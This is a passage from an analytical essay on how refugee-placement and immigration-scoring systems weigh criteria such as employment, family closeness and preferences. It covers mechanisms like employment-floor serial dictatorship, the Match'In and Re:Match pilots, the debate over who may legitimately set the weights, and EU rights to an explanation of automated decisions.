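HIAS, the agency behind Annie MOORE, used a different program, RUTH, for Ukrainians who needed a private sponsor to enter the United States. RUTH recorded where refugees wanted to live. *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (Farajzadeh, Killea et al., 2023) reports that the preferences of more than 85 families varied widely. Los Angeles was the most common first choice. Sacramento ranked much lower, although it has a known Ukrainian community, so a cultural score based on counting co-nationals would have predicted these families' preferences poorly.

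Ignoring preferences can also drive people away. *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (Olberg and Seuken, 2022) cites a case from Finland, where some families cancelled their asylum applications because the authorities did not consider what they wanted.

But families often know little about the places on offer. HIAS first asked them to rank every location feasible for them, and many left the list incomplete. The researchers concluded that choices below the third were probably poorly informed, so HIAS now asks only for the top three and for a yes or no on each of the others. In Re:Match, a project that moved Ukrainians from Poland to Germany, 46% of participants put a large city first (Smith, Celeste and colleagues, 2024, *Re:Match*). Many assumed that small German towns lacked the services they needed, and didn't know how easily they could reach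 a bigger city by train. Staff began to explain this, and to warn that housing might be harder to find quickly in a large city. This advice is useful, but staff who know which towns have empty apartments could also use it to steer people towards them.

A family's ranking may also reflect only one member's preferences. In RUTH, the main applicant filled in the form, so the teenage daughter who would rather live in A might never have a say.

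Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020) note in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* that governments want refugees to support themselves, and fear that letting them choose where to live would spread them unevenly and create ethnic enclaves. A capacity limit for each town addresses the uneven spread, but not the enclaves or whether refugees find work.

### Choosing in turn above an employment floor

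Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller's mechanism addresses the worry about work. It lets families choose, but sets a minimum for the average predicted employment of everyone placed. The office calls this floor ḡ and proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that some placement within the towns' capacities reaches the floor.
2. Each family ranks the places it has a view about and can leave the rest tied at the bottom. The office puts the families in random order.
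3. When a family's turn comes, the software tries its first choice. The family gets that place if there is room and if the software could still place everyone else so that the average stays at or above ḡ. Otherwise the software tries the family's next choice.
4. If no place on its list passes, the family waits until the end. The software then places all the waiting families where their total predicted employment is highest.

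With n families, the test in step 3 for family i and place l is

(employment already settled + gᵢ(l) + best total still possible for everyone else) ÷ n ≥ ḡ

where gᵢ(l) is the family's predicted chance of work in that place.

Suppose each town in the three-town example has one opening, two other families also need a place, and the original family chooses first.

| | Chance of work in A | In B | In C | Ranking |
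|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original family | 60% | 45% | 30% | C, B, A |
| Second family | 50% | 30% | 40% | B, A, C |
| Third family | 20% | 30% | 25% | A, B, C |

The next table gives the result for different floors.

| Floor | Original family | Second family | Third family | Average chance of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | B | A | 26.7% |
| 35% | C | A | B | 36.7% |
| 38% | B | A | C | 40.0% |
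| 42% | A | C | B | 43.3% |

With a floor of 35%, the original family can have C, because sending the second family to A and the third to B would still give an average of 36.7%. The second family then asks for B. That would leave only A for the third family and bring the average down to 26.7%, so the software gives the second family A instead. With a floor of 38%, the original family can't have C at all.

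Raising the floor moves the original family from C to B and then to A, much as shifting weight from family to jobs did, even though nobody gave closeness to relatives a weight here. The designer still judges how much work matters, but now does so by setting the floor. The designer also chose to have the floor protect employment and not, say, earnings or health.

But a floor on the average distributes the burden differently from a weight. The first family used up most of the slack by taking a town where its chance of work was 30%, so the second family could not have B, even though B still had room. In another draw, the second family might have gone first.

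Taking turns can also miss a fair compromise. Acharya and colleagues describe two people who want the same place. Whoever goes first gets it, and the floor then forces the other into their last choice. Giving each person their second choice would also meet the floor, but no order of turns produces that result. This compromise resembles the even town that no weighted sum could select.

Olberg and Seuken independently designed almost the same mechanism. They call it a constrained random serial dictatorship, after the economists' term for letting people choose one after another. The software first finds z*, the highest total employment that any placement could reach. Officials choose a fraction α of z* to protect. The software then draws families at random and gives each its highest-ranked place that has room and still allows a total of at least αz*.

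The main difference is that officials set the floor as a share of the best possible result. In the three-family example, the best average is 43.3%. If officials are willing to give up a tenth of that, the floor is 39% and the original family goes to B.

### What happens as the floor rises

Acharya and colleagues tried their mechanism on 561 refugee families who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016 and had no ties that fixed their destination. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences among the agency's roughly 40 locations. They used earlier refugees' moves in the first 90 days to predict how likely each family was to leave each location, and assumed that families would prefer the locations they were least likely to leave. They ranked each family's top ten and treated the rest as tied.

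| | Floor too low to matter | Highest possible floor |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted employment | 41% | 52% |
| Families placed in one of their top three | 25% | 15% |

Over the whole range, raising employment by 11 points lowers top-three placements by 10 points. The loss per point of employment is small at first and grows as employment rises, so a government that set the floor at its maximum would give up the most top-three placements for the last few points of employment.

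Even with a very low floor, only a quarter of families got one of their top three choices, because most seemed to want the same places. The average correlation between two families' rankings was 0.67.

The 41% also depends on how many places families ranked. If a family can't have any place it ranked, the software sends it to the best available place for work. Families that know less about the places can rank fewer of them, so more of these families are placed according to the state's aim. When the researchers used complete rankings instead of the top ten, average predicted employment fell to 36%.

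These figures depend on how accurately the families' preferences were inferred. The places a family seemed to prefer were almost unrelated to where it had the best job prospects, with an average correlation of 0.03. That is odd, since Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that refugees move mostly for work and to join people of their own origin. Perhaps moves in the first 90 days are a poor guide to what people want. Families who can't afford to leave would also appear satisfied with their placement. When the researchers tried to correct for the cost of moving, the share of families who got a top-three place was lower at every floor.

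Olberg and Seuken simulated 100 families and 26 locations, with job chances and preferences drawn at random within set ranges. Giving up 10% of the best possible employment multiplied the number of families who got their first choice by about 2.4. When families ranked only a few places, that number rose from about 8 to 27 in 100. The mechanism also helped when families tended to prefer places with worse job prospects. These results show that the method can work, but the size of the gain for real refugees could be quite different.

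Acharya and colleagues suggest ways to ease the trade-off. An office could tell families their predicted chance of work in each place before they rank the places. If this brought their preferences closer to their job prospects, raising the floor would keep fewer families from their top choices. An office could also let families choose early if their chance of work is much the same everywhere, since their choices hardly affect the average. Letting them go first raised the share of top-three placements, but the researchers warn that it could systematically favor people from certain backgrounds.

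### When a family gains by misreporting

If families choose in turn, lying about their ranking doesn't help them. By the time a family's turn comes, earlier choices have determined which places are left, and an honest list gets it the one it prefers most.

This holds only if the family has no preference among the places it leaves unranked. If the form has room for ten places and the family would hate some of the others, it might do better to replace a popular favorite it is unlikely to get with a less popular town it would accept.

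Olberg and Seuken also tested their constrained rank value mechanism, which families can manipulate. It gives points for each choice it satisfies, for example 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, and picks the placement with the most points among those that protect enough employment.

Suppose the original family and the second family both rank the towns C, B, A, the third ranks them A, B, C, and every placement meets the floor. The third family gets A. Giving C to either of the others and B to the one left over yields 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 points, so the two options tie. If the second family falsely claims that B is its last choice, sending it there earns only 1/3 of a point. Giving it C still yields 2.5 points, while giving C to the original family now yields 2.33, so the second family gets C by lying. If the families chose in turn and the second family chose right after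 the original one, the same lie would put it in A instead of B, which it prefers.

The rank value mechanism is attractive because it satisfied more people in the simulations. Giving up 10% of employment produced about 4.3 times as many first-choice placements. But the simulations assumed that everyone reported their preferences honestly. Olberg and Seuken point out that a family would need some knowledge of the job forecasts and of other families' preferences to cheat successfully, and they leave open whether anyone could do so in practice. Advisers who saw many cases might well learn how to do it.

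RUTH also made it safe for families to report their preferences honestly, but it used waiting time instead of a floor. When a sponsor came forward in a city, HIAS offered the match to the first suitable family already waiting for that city. If there was none, the offer went to the first suitable family in the main queue, which could accept it or join the queue for its favorite city. A family that chose to wait in effect showed how many weeks it would wait for a city it preferred. By mid-April 2023 the program had relocated 40 families, or 136 people, after an average wait of 16 days. Only four of these families had turned down an offer so that they could wait for San Francisco or New York, and two of the four waited 41 and 50 days.

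### Match'In

Germany assigns asylum seekers to states and then to municipalities mainly by quota. From 2021 to 2025 the Match'In team worked with Hesse, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate on an alternative and tested it in more than 20 municipalities with adults traveling alone. People tell the system their wishes, but its designers set most of the weights.

*Match'In*, by Sauer, Wenzel and colleagues, describes a system in which some answers take a person out of the matching. Someone with a legal right to join close family in a municipality goes there directly, so the nearest relatives are a constraint rather than a weighted criterion. Everyone else is matched on about 60 criteria, grouped into main categories such as housing, work, education and hobbies. The categories have equal weight, and the criteria within a category share its weight.

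Each special protection need instead has its own weight, between 6 and 10, and the weights are added together. A woman traveling alone gets 8, for example, and more if she is also pregnant.

Participants can double the weight of one category. With six equal categories, this would raise the chosen category's share of the total weight from 17% to 29%. The designers limited people's influence so that nobody could push the result toward a place they already had in mind.

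A set of 64 rules then turns the answers into an imaginary ideal municipality. For example, if someone has difficulty with stairs, the ideal municipality gets the top score for accessible housing. The software ranks the real municipalities by their similarity to this ideal on 87 features, and officials decide where to place the person.

Equal weights are also a judgment, and here they make hobbies count as much as work. The team defends this by arguing that both matter equally for integration. In one of its focus groups, a refugee said that her teaching job had been the key to settling in. Another named his football club, which had helped him get into university and find somewhere to live. Equal weights don't fit either of them particularly well, and doubling the weight of one category only partly solves the problem.

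FAU reports that the project won broad acceptance, including among people who were skeptical at first, but that collecting the data took a lot of time. It also concludes that the matches fit better than largely random placement. These findings rest on small numbers, as officials in Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate had made only 78 final placements by September 2024 (Bendel and Müller, 2024, *Match'In*). The participants were similar in age, sex and marital status, and the team did not claim they were representative.

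Municipalities' match scores ranged from 24% to 51% in Hesse and from 27% to 67% in Rhineland-Palatinate. The software can therefore distinguish between municipalities, but researchers would have to follow people after they arrive to learn whether they fare better where the score is higher. In Rhineland-Palatinate, cities scored between 34% and 67% and rural districts between 27% and 39%. If officials always chose the municipality with the top score, the cities would probably receive far more people than the rural districts, which is what governments fear from free choice.

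The extension to families, part of Match'In's second phase, runs from July 2025 to December 2026 and adds criteria such as childcare and activities for teenagers. The team is also trying to avoid disadvantaging anyone because of age, gender or special needs. In the three-town example, the designers would also have to set weights within the household, deciding how much the daughter's preference for A counts against her parents' preference for C. A separate project, due to run until November 2027, is developing an app that lets asylum seekers enter their own data, which social workers have entered so far.

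### Re:Match

Re:Match took its weights only from the participants. Between April and September 2023 it moved 78 Ukrainians, in 34 households, from Poland to Braunschweig, Düsseldorf, Kiel, Rottenburg am Neckar, Salzgitter and Troisdorf. Participants rated the importance of 16 features, such as job training, an Orthodox community and nearness to friends or family. The software ruled out cities that lacked suitable housing or medical support, scored the rest for each household by these ratings, and chose the set of placements with the best overall match for the group. Designers still chose the 16 features and decided to maximize the group's total.

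Smith and colleagues counted how often people got the features they cared about most.

| Feature | Participants who gave it a top rating | Share of these who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Work in their field | 85% | 91% |
| Ukrainian cultural groups | 67% | 81% |
| Ukrainian community | 67% | 65% |
| Orthodox community | 29% | 81% |
| Nearness to friends or family | 29% | 25% |

"Got it" means only that the city offered the feature, so 91% is not an employment rate. The project did well on culture but badly on relatives, because the six cities included few of the places where people's relatives lived. Preferences can't help much when none of the available cities meets them. In their summary, Smith and colleagues put the success rate at 50% or more for every feature, which the 25% contradicts.

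Of those offered a match, 42% withdrew. Most gave an unrelated emergency as the reason, and the evaluators found no link between withdrawal and the quality of the match. The withdrawal rate was 60% among households of four or more, so the results are less informative about large families.

Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:Match* (2025) gives 12-month results from a survey answered by 32 adults, 68% of those invited. Twenty-nine still lived in the city the software had chosen, and the other three had moved less than an hour away because they couldn't find affordable housing. Twenty people (63%) said the city still seemed a good match, and 94% would recommend the program, but only 38% felt like members of the community.

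Only four of the 32 had a job, and three of those four were also in education. More than half were in full-time language classes. The evaluators compared their findings with a separate survey of 6,754 Ukrainians in Germany, 18% of whom had found work after about a year. But 91% of the Re:Match group had enrolled in a language course, compared with 75% in the larger survey.

Neither comparison shows much about the effect of the matching. Re:Match participants had volunteered to move, many were mothers with children, and they received help with travel, housing and registration that other refugees may not have had. There were only 32 respondents, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about three points. The project also had no control group. A fair test would have assigned some of the volunteers to the same six cities at random and given them the same help. The high share who stayed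 is hard to interpret too, because Ukrainians who receive benefits can face limits on moving to another German city, although some states have lifted these limits.

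## Justifying the weights and deciding who may set them

Match'In's designers gave hobbies as much weight as work, while Re:Match let the participants set the weights. An office that uses one set of weights for everybody has to choose among many that reasonable people would defend. In 2020, OPTN, the US transplant network, asked the wider transplant community and its own lung committee to compare the same criteria, and their answers differed considerably. The table compares those answers, from OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*, with the weights that took effect in 2023.

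| Criterion | Community | Committee, August | Committee, October | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 17.9% | 27.7% | 28.5% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 19.4% | 9.9% | 12.9% | 25% |
| Being a child | 22.3% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Being hard to match | 17.8% | 19.2% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 9.8% | – | 6.3% | 10% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because they leave out other criteria. The community gave survival after a transplant about twice the weight that the committee gave it in August. After seeing the community's results, the committee answered again in October and moved slightly closer to the community's weight for survival after a transplant, but further from its weight for children. None of these three sets of weights became policy.

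Nobody here was obviously mistaken, so the authority of one set of weights has to come from something else. A set might have authority because it matches the real importance of the goods, because a fair process produced it, or because the people it binds had a say in it.

### Whether weights can be correct

Who sets the weights would hardly matter if an office could show that they were correct. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot doubts that anyone can show this in many important cases. He imagines 1,000 patients and a budget that can treat 500. Half have a serious form of a disease, and treatment would give each of them the equivalent of one extra year in full health. The other half are less ill but would gain two such years each. Treating the sicker half therefore gives up 500 healthy years. Boot argues that need and benefit have no common unit and that neither is definitely more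 important. He concludes that they have no determinate weights and that nobody can give a complete and impartial justification for either choice.

The argument applies only when neither value clearly outranks the other and the differences are significant. Outside those conditions, some weights are wrong. An office that gave more weight to a football club than to safe housing could not defend that choice by saying the two have no common unit. Ruling out wrong weights therefore often narrows the choice without settling it, just as family weights from 0.20 to 0.30 ruled out town C but left both A and B as options.

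### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known procedural answer comes from debates about which health care to fund. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin called it accountability for reasonableness. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* describes its starting premise, that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. The approach also relies on distinguishing a right decision from a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they think it was wrong.

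Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, set out the four conditions. Applied to a placement office, they are:

- Publicity: the office makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- Relevance: fair-minded people can recognize those reasons as relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation that they can justify to each other.
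- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the office can change it in response.
- Enforcement: the office or an outside regulator makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Canada's points only partly meet the publicity condition. Anyone can read the grid, and the immigration department has said that siblings help newcomers integrate, but that doesn't explain why having a sibling earns 15 points rather than 5 or 40.

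The relevance condition rules out some popular weights. In the European experiment described earlier, voters were less likely to accept Muslims than otherwise similar Christians. A Muslim applicant has no reason to accept that preference as a ground for refusal, even if the government counted the votes fairly. But somebody has to judge which reasons are relevant, so the framework isn't purely procedural.

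A process can meet all four conditions and still produce poor weights. An office could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and give family a weight of 0.02, citing concern about employment, which is a relevant reason. Charlton and DiStefano make the general point in *The ethical canary* that procedural approaches may be indeterminate and may not be enough to ensure justice.

### Letting a process choose among reasonable rankings

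Each approach supplies something the other lacks, so it makes sense to combine them, as Herlitz proposes. Reasons from the decision process then serve as "tiebreakers" among options the criteria leave unranked. If an authorized panel votes for a family weight of 0.30 over 0.20, its vote is a reason to send the family to B instead of A.

A critic can object that this is still arbitrary, because if nothing about jobs or relatives favors 0.30, the panel could have set the weight by tossing a coin, at less expense. In *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, Eyal (2024) considers two common defenses of deliberation in such cases, that it produces a definite answer and that it treats the losers with respect. He argues that neither justifies democratic deliberation on health policy.

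Part of the reply is that a weight can be arbitrary in its exact value but not in how it is applied. A speed limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary in that 48 would have done as well, but it doesn't depend on a police officer's mood or on who is driving. The same is true of a weight of 0.30 if the office fixes it in advance and applies it to everyone. Adding a fourth criterion to break the tie would not avoid the problem, because it would need a weight too.

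This reply supports a fixed rule more than it supports deliberation, because an office could also toss a coin once and keep the result for a year. Deliberation is better than a coin toss only if it might bring out new reasons. For instance, a panel might learn that many parents can't take a job unless a relative looks after the children, which would be a reason to change the range of weights.

Whoever sets the weights should set them for the whole system. Suppose two families have relatives in C, where each would have a 30% chance of work. In A, the first family would have a 60% chance and the second 62%. One officer, using a low weight on family, sends the first family to A. Another, using a high weight, sends the second to C. Both weights are reasonable, but sending the first family to C and the second to A would still have placed one family near relatives, and the other would have had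 a 62% chance of work instead of 60%. Letting individual officers set the weights also leaves more room for prejudice.

### Whether outsiders should have a say

Candidates will prefer different weights, so no set of weights will get unanimous consent. A more realistic demand is that the people the weights bind should have a say in setting them. In immigration, most of those people live abroad and cannot vote in the country that scores them.

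Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that democracies owe them a say anyway:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercive power to everyone it subjects to that power, through political processes in which they can take part.
2. Border controls subject foreigners as well as citizens to coercion, including detention and deportation.
3. So a democratic state must justify its border controls to foreigners too, through processes in which they can take part.

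Abizadeh rejects the objection that democratic self-government includes a people's right to decide who may join. He replies that this assumes we already know who the people are, which citizens can't settle by voting because somebody would first have to decide who gets a vote. He accepts that a state may control entry alone if institutions in which foreigners also take part have given it that power. Almost no such institutions exist, so he considers present border regimes illegitimate by democratic standards, though he doesn't conclude that borders must be open.

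David Miller disagrees with Abizadeh. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, Miller (2010) distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that prevention need not undermine a person's autonomy. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, recounts one of Miller's examples, in which Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him to a certain Thai restaurant. She rules out one option without coercing him. Abizadeh changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but Jane is plainly coercing him. Abizadeh adds that Miller's distinction would exempt the law against murder from democratic justification, since that law also only prevents people from doing something.

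Abizadeh seems to be right about coercion, because states enforce their borders with physical force. His first premise, that a state must always justify its use of force democratically to the people it coerces, is easier to doubt, and Miller also rejects it in *Strangers in Our Midst*. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits that duty to people who are subject to coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. Under that limit, Canada would probably not owe democratic justification to a skilled worker who chooses to apply there and could apply elsewhere.

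Miller does think states owe something to the people they refuse. In *Selecting Immigrants* (2015), he compares them to job applicants, who have no right to the job but are entitled to a fair procedure and to reasons if they don't get it. The reasons must be good ones given the policy's legitimate aims, even if the applicant disagrees with them. A state can cite a need for certain skills, for example, but not skin color. So both philosophers think a state must be able to justify its selection to the people it turns away, but they disagree about whether those people should also help make the rules.

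Neither Miller's view nor Abizadeh's supports treating a consultation like Canada's as a vote, when most survey respondents were hoping to immigrate. For Miller, their answers could be useful evidence without giving them any authority over the points. Abizadeh's argument would extend real participation beyond the foreigners who had heard of the survey and had a profile to protect, because border controls also apply to people with no chance of admission under the existing points.

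Refugee placement differs from visa selection because a Swiss official who assigns an asylum seeker to a canton requires that person to live there. As Abizadeh describes Miller's position, laws that compel people to do something specific need democratic justification. Even on Miller's view, then, people awaiting placement have a stronger claim to a say than visa applicants do, although they usually can't vote either. A placement office could partly meet that claim by including former refugees on the body that sets its weights.

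### Legislators, ministers, experts and the public

Legislators have the best claim to decide what a score is for and which criteria it may not use. Hutton Ferris and Kniess point out that elected officials answer to voters, have to weigh one policy area against others, and can build the support that keeps a policy in place. But legislatures can't debate every weight, and a minister can act much faster. Canada's new points took effect 18 days after the minister announced them. Speed helps when people find ways to fake a criterion, but it leaves little time for objections.

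Experts are better placed to build scales and forecasts, and to keep decisions consistent over time. They also tend to have similar backgrounds and may miss the same things. They can't determine how much a sister should count from their knowledge of transplants or labor markets, so they need not make the final decision on weights. In 2025, OPTN's board overruled its lung committee on one weight.

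Citizens' assemblies of randomly chosen members of the public could point out some of what experts miss. Hutton Ferris and Kniess imagine members who keep demanding limousines to dialysis, until officials consider ordinary taxis and find them cheaper than ambulances. Public involvement can also go badly, as it did in the late 1980s, when a public consultation on Oregon's Medicaid program ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. Hutton Ferris and Kniess find no evidence that assemblies reliably improve decisions.

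Small groups are also a poor guide to what the public wants, as *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* argues. Suppose 55% of the public would put more weight on family. A random panel of 25 people would have a majority against it about three times in ten, even before anyone tried to persuade them. Panels of 10 to 25 people that meet over several weekends have cost between £30,000 and £100,000.

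To learn how a rule affects people, it makes sense to ask them. Refugees can say how much of their chance of finding a job they would give up to live near relatives, and local officials know which services are full. Both groups also have their own interests, which is a reason to let them give evidence and propose changes but not make the final decision. A workable arrangement would be for the legislature to set the aims and constraints, and for a minister or board to choose weights within a published range after hearing from experts and affected people.

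### Drawing lots

Suppose one invitation is left and reasonable people would give anywhere from 5 to 30 points for a sibling. How some applicants rank will depend on which weight in that range the office uses.

| Candidate | Points before siblings | Total if a sibling is worth 5 | Total if a sibling is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no sibling | 450 | **450** | 450 |
| Ben, one sibling | 430 | 435 | **460** |
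| Chloe, one sibling | 425 | 430 | 455 |

Ana ranks first at one end of the range of weights and Ben at the other, so the office could draw lots between them. Chloe should not be in the draw, because she ranks below Ben whatever weight is given to having a sibling.

The office could instead draw the number of sibling points at random and then rank everyone as usual. This never puts Chloe ahead of Ben, which makes it easier to use with thousands of candidates. If every value from 5 to 30 is equally likely, Ana wins 60% of the time, because she is ahead whenever a sibling is worth less than 20 points. However, everyone with a sibling gains or loses together from a single draw.

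Miller says a state may not use "merely arbitrary methods" to choose immigrants. That seems to count against a lottery that ignores relevant differences between candidates, but not against one used only when there is no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Canada could give candidates with equal scores equal chances by drawing lots, instead of ranking them by when they submitted their profiles.

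Australia uses random selection much more broadly for people from Tuvalu, a Pacific island country at extreme risk from climate change. Up to 280 people a year, including dependants, can move to Australia under the Falepili Mobility Pathway. The Department of Home Affairs' *Pacific Engagement visa (subclass 192)* sets out the terms. Main applicants must be adult citizens of Tuvalu who were born there or have a parent or grandparent who was. They must not be New Zealand citizens, and they must meet health and character requirements. They don't need to have a job offer or a particular skill, or to pass an English test. Registering costs 25 Australian dollars, and a couple with two children selected in the draw pay another 350 in total to apply for permanent residence.

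So the scheme has constraints but no weights. Australia never compares applicants' claims, so the draw isn't a tie-break between equally strong ones. A fisherman has the same chance as a nurse, which avoids any dispute about what their skills are worth. But it also means that Australia can't favor a family whose home floods, or prevent several nurses from leaving Tuvalu in the same year. SBS reports that some experts object to the random selection. Demand is high, and The Nightly's *More than half the population of Tuvalu applies for landmark Australian visa* covers the response to the first ballot. PINA's *Tuvaluans get second shot at Australia visa under Falepili pathway* (2026) reports that more than 100 people had moved before the second ballot opened in May 2026.

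Tuvaluans also had more say in this scheme than most applicants have in a points system, because their government negotiated the treaty that created it. In return, according to Devpolicy's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025), Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other states. Either side can withdraw with 12 months' notice. The treaty is closer to the joint control of borders that Abizadeh has in mind, but he also requires people to take part as equals, and a country that the sea may make uninhabitable is not in a strong bargaining position.

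### What a written justification should contain

A body that sets weights should publish a justification for each criterion. For closeness to relatives, the official in the three-town example might write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | To let families live near relatives for the family's own sake. The job forecasts already include relatives' help in finding work. |
| Scale | 1 for the same town, 0.3 for two hours away, 0 for five hours or more |
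| Trade-off rate | Having relatives in town makes up for an 18-point drop in the chance of a job |
| Rejected alternatives | A rate of 5 points, because families said they would give up more. Always placing families with their relatives, because some would lose too much chance of work. |
| Who loses | Families who would rather have had the better job prospects, and families without relatives nearby who miss the last place in a town |
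| Review | 1 December 2027, using data on who found work, who moved away and how families rate their placement |

The trade-off rate has to be included because a list of points alone would not show a change like Canada's in November 2026, which made the sibling points count for less.

When officials justify the weights, they may be most tempted to leave out who loses, but Miller holds that the state owes its reasons to these people. A candidate who just misses the cut-off in Canada should be able to find out why having a brother there counts for less than a year of work in a high-wage occupation.

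The review date gives people who argued for a different rate another chance to make their case. The office should say in advance what evidence would lead it to change the rate. For example, if most of the families it placed near relatives moved away within a year to find work, 18 points would probably be too high.

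## Challenging a decision and challenging the weights

The official's weight on closeness to relatives is due for review in December 2027, but a family that has just learned it is going to B can't wait that long. If the parents wanted C, they need to know what they can object to and who can change it. They could challenge a fact, a proxy or scale, a weight, or the list of criteria.

| What the family challenges | What it might argue | Result if the official agrees |
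|---|---|---|
| A fact | An employer in C has promised the father work, so the chance of a job there is well above 30% | C wins if the true chance is above 39.6% |
| A proxy or scale | The aunt can't help from two hours away, so B should get 0 for closeness instead of 0.3 | B falls to 0.45 and A wins with 0.50 |
| A weight | Living near relatives should count for more than 0.3 | C wins if the weight rises far enough |
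| The list of criteria | The score leaves out what the aunt would gain | C wins if her gain also gets a weight of 0.3 |

The job scale still runs from 30% to 60%. The family's argument about the aunt's two-hour journey is reasonable, but if the official accepted it, he or she would send the family to A, the town farthest from the aunt.

Most appeal routes reach only the facts. There is a good reason for this, since an officer who raised the weight on family for one household would be treating it differently from all the others. But then people need some other way to challenge the scales, weights and criteria. The Netherlands shows why. According to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, only first-degree relatives, such as parents and children, determine which municipality an adult refugee goes to. The mother in the example could prove where her sister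 lives and still gain nothing, because her real disagreement is with the rule. (For unaccompanied children, officials also consider aunts and uncles.)

US patients waiting for a lung transplant have an option between challenging a decision and challenging the weights. A review board can approve an exception that gives a patient different points on one criterion. This in effect corrects how that criterion is scored for that patient without changing the weights.

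### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data an office holds about them and have mistakes corrected. Article 22 also gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for instance where a law authorizes such decisions, but the person must still have safeguards, normally including the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

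In refugee placement an official usually makes the final choice, so Article 22 often won't apply. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A placement tool might therefore be covered if officials nearly always accept its suggestions.

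Where the rule does apply, the explanation has to be usable. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scores, the Court held that people are entitled to learn which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data, and that sending them a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would help the family with its challenge about the father's job, but not with one about the weights.

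The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. High-risk systems must also meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. However, it is uncertain whether these rules will cover refugee placement and when they would apply to it.

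According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as migration from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is not clear whether the right to an explanation is delayed too. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so an agency could argue that no system has that status until December 2027.

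The Act's list for migration and asylum covers lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help authorities decide applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and tools that identify people. Choosing a town for somebody who already has a permit doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A lawyer could argue that placement belongs under the separate entry for essential public services because it involves housing, but that entry mainly concerns whether people receive a benefit, not where they receive it. Keeping a human in charge wouldn't settle whether the system is high-risk, because the Commission's draft guidelines base that classification only on a system's intended purpose, according to Cuatrecasas.

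A fixed grid like Canada's would probably fall outside the Act even if an EU country adopted it, because one of the European Commission's examples for the migration entries treats a "rules engine" as not being AI. The Act's duties would therefore depend on whether software learned its predictions from data, although a weight in a published grid can matter just as much to the person it excludes.

Ordinary administrative law doesn't depend on that distinction. For decisions on refugee status, European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum* (2026) lists the right to be heard, the duty to give reasons and the right to an effective remedy among the core guarantees. But courts may ask how much the software influenced a decision. Drimble's *Rechtbank* (2026) reports a case that four Turkish asylum seekers brought in Haarlem after the Dutch immigration service rejected their applications. The service's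 decisions had not mentioned that it used a program called CaseMatcher. In September 2026 the court found that the program had no direct influence on the decisions. Under a test like that, applicants who base a challenge on the software may have to show how it affected an official, which is hard to do from outside.

### What courts have done with points

Canada's immigration law lets people ask the Federal Court to review a decision, if a judge first gives permission. They have 15 days to apply if the matter arose in Canada and 60 days if it arose abroad. The court asks whether the decision was reasonable. If it wasn't, the court usually sends the case to another officer. This works well if, say, an officer overlooked proof that a candidate has a brother in Toronto.

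A court challenge works much less well against the number of points given for a sibling. The minister sets the grid under powers that Parliament granted, so a court would ask whether the minister stayed within those powers. It is unlikely to decide that a sibling deserves 30 points instead of 15. A candidate who never gets an invitation also has no refusal to challenge in court.

British courts have gone further by examining how the government made its rules. The UK's points system once required some graduates to have £800 in savings, and separate guidance added that they must have held the money for three months. In *Pankina* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that the Home Office could not refuse people for failing the three-month requirement, because it had not laid that requirement before Parliament. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Alvi* (2012) to a list of occupations that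 counted as skilled. The government responded by putting such lists into the formal rules. The litigation gave Parliament a chance to scrutinize the criteria, but much of their content survived.

In *HSMP Forum* (2008), a group of skilled migrants challenged the government for making its points test for extending their visas harder after they had moved to Britain. The High Court held that the government could not apply the new test to people already in the program, though it could still use it for newcomers. The court protected people who had relied on the old points and did not decide which set of points was better.

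### The Dutch study of GeoMatch

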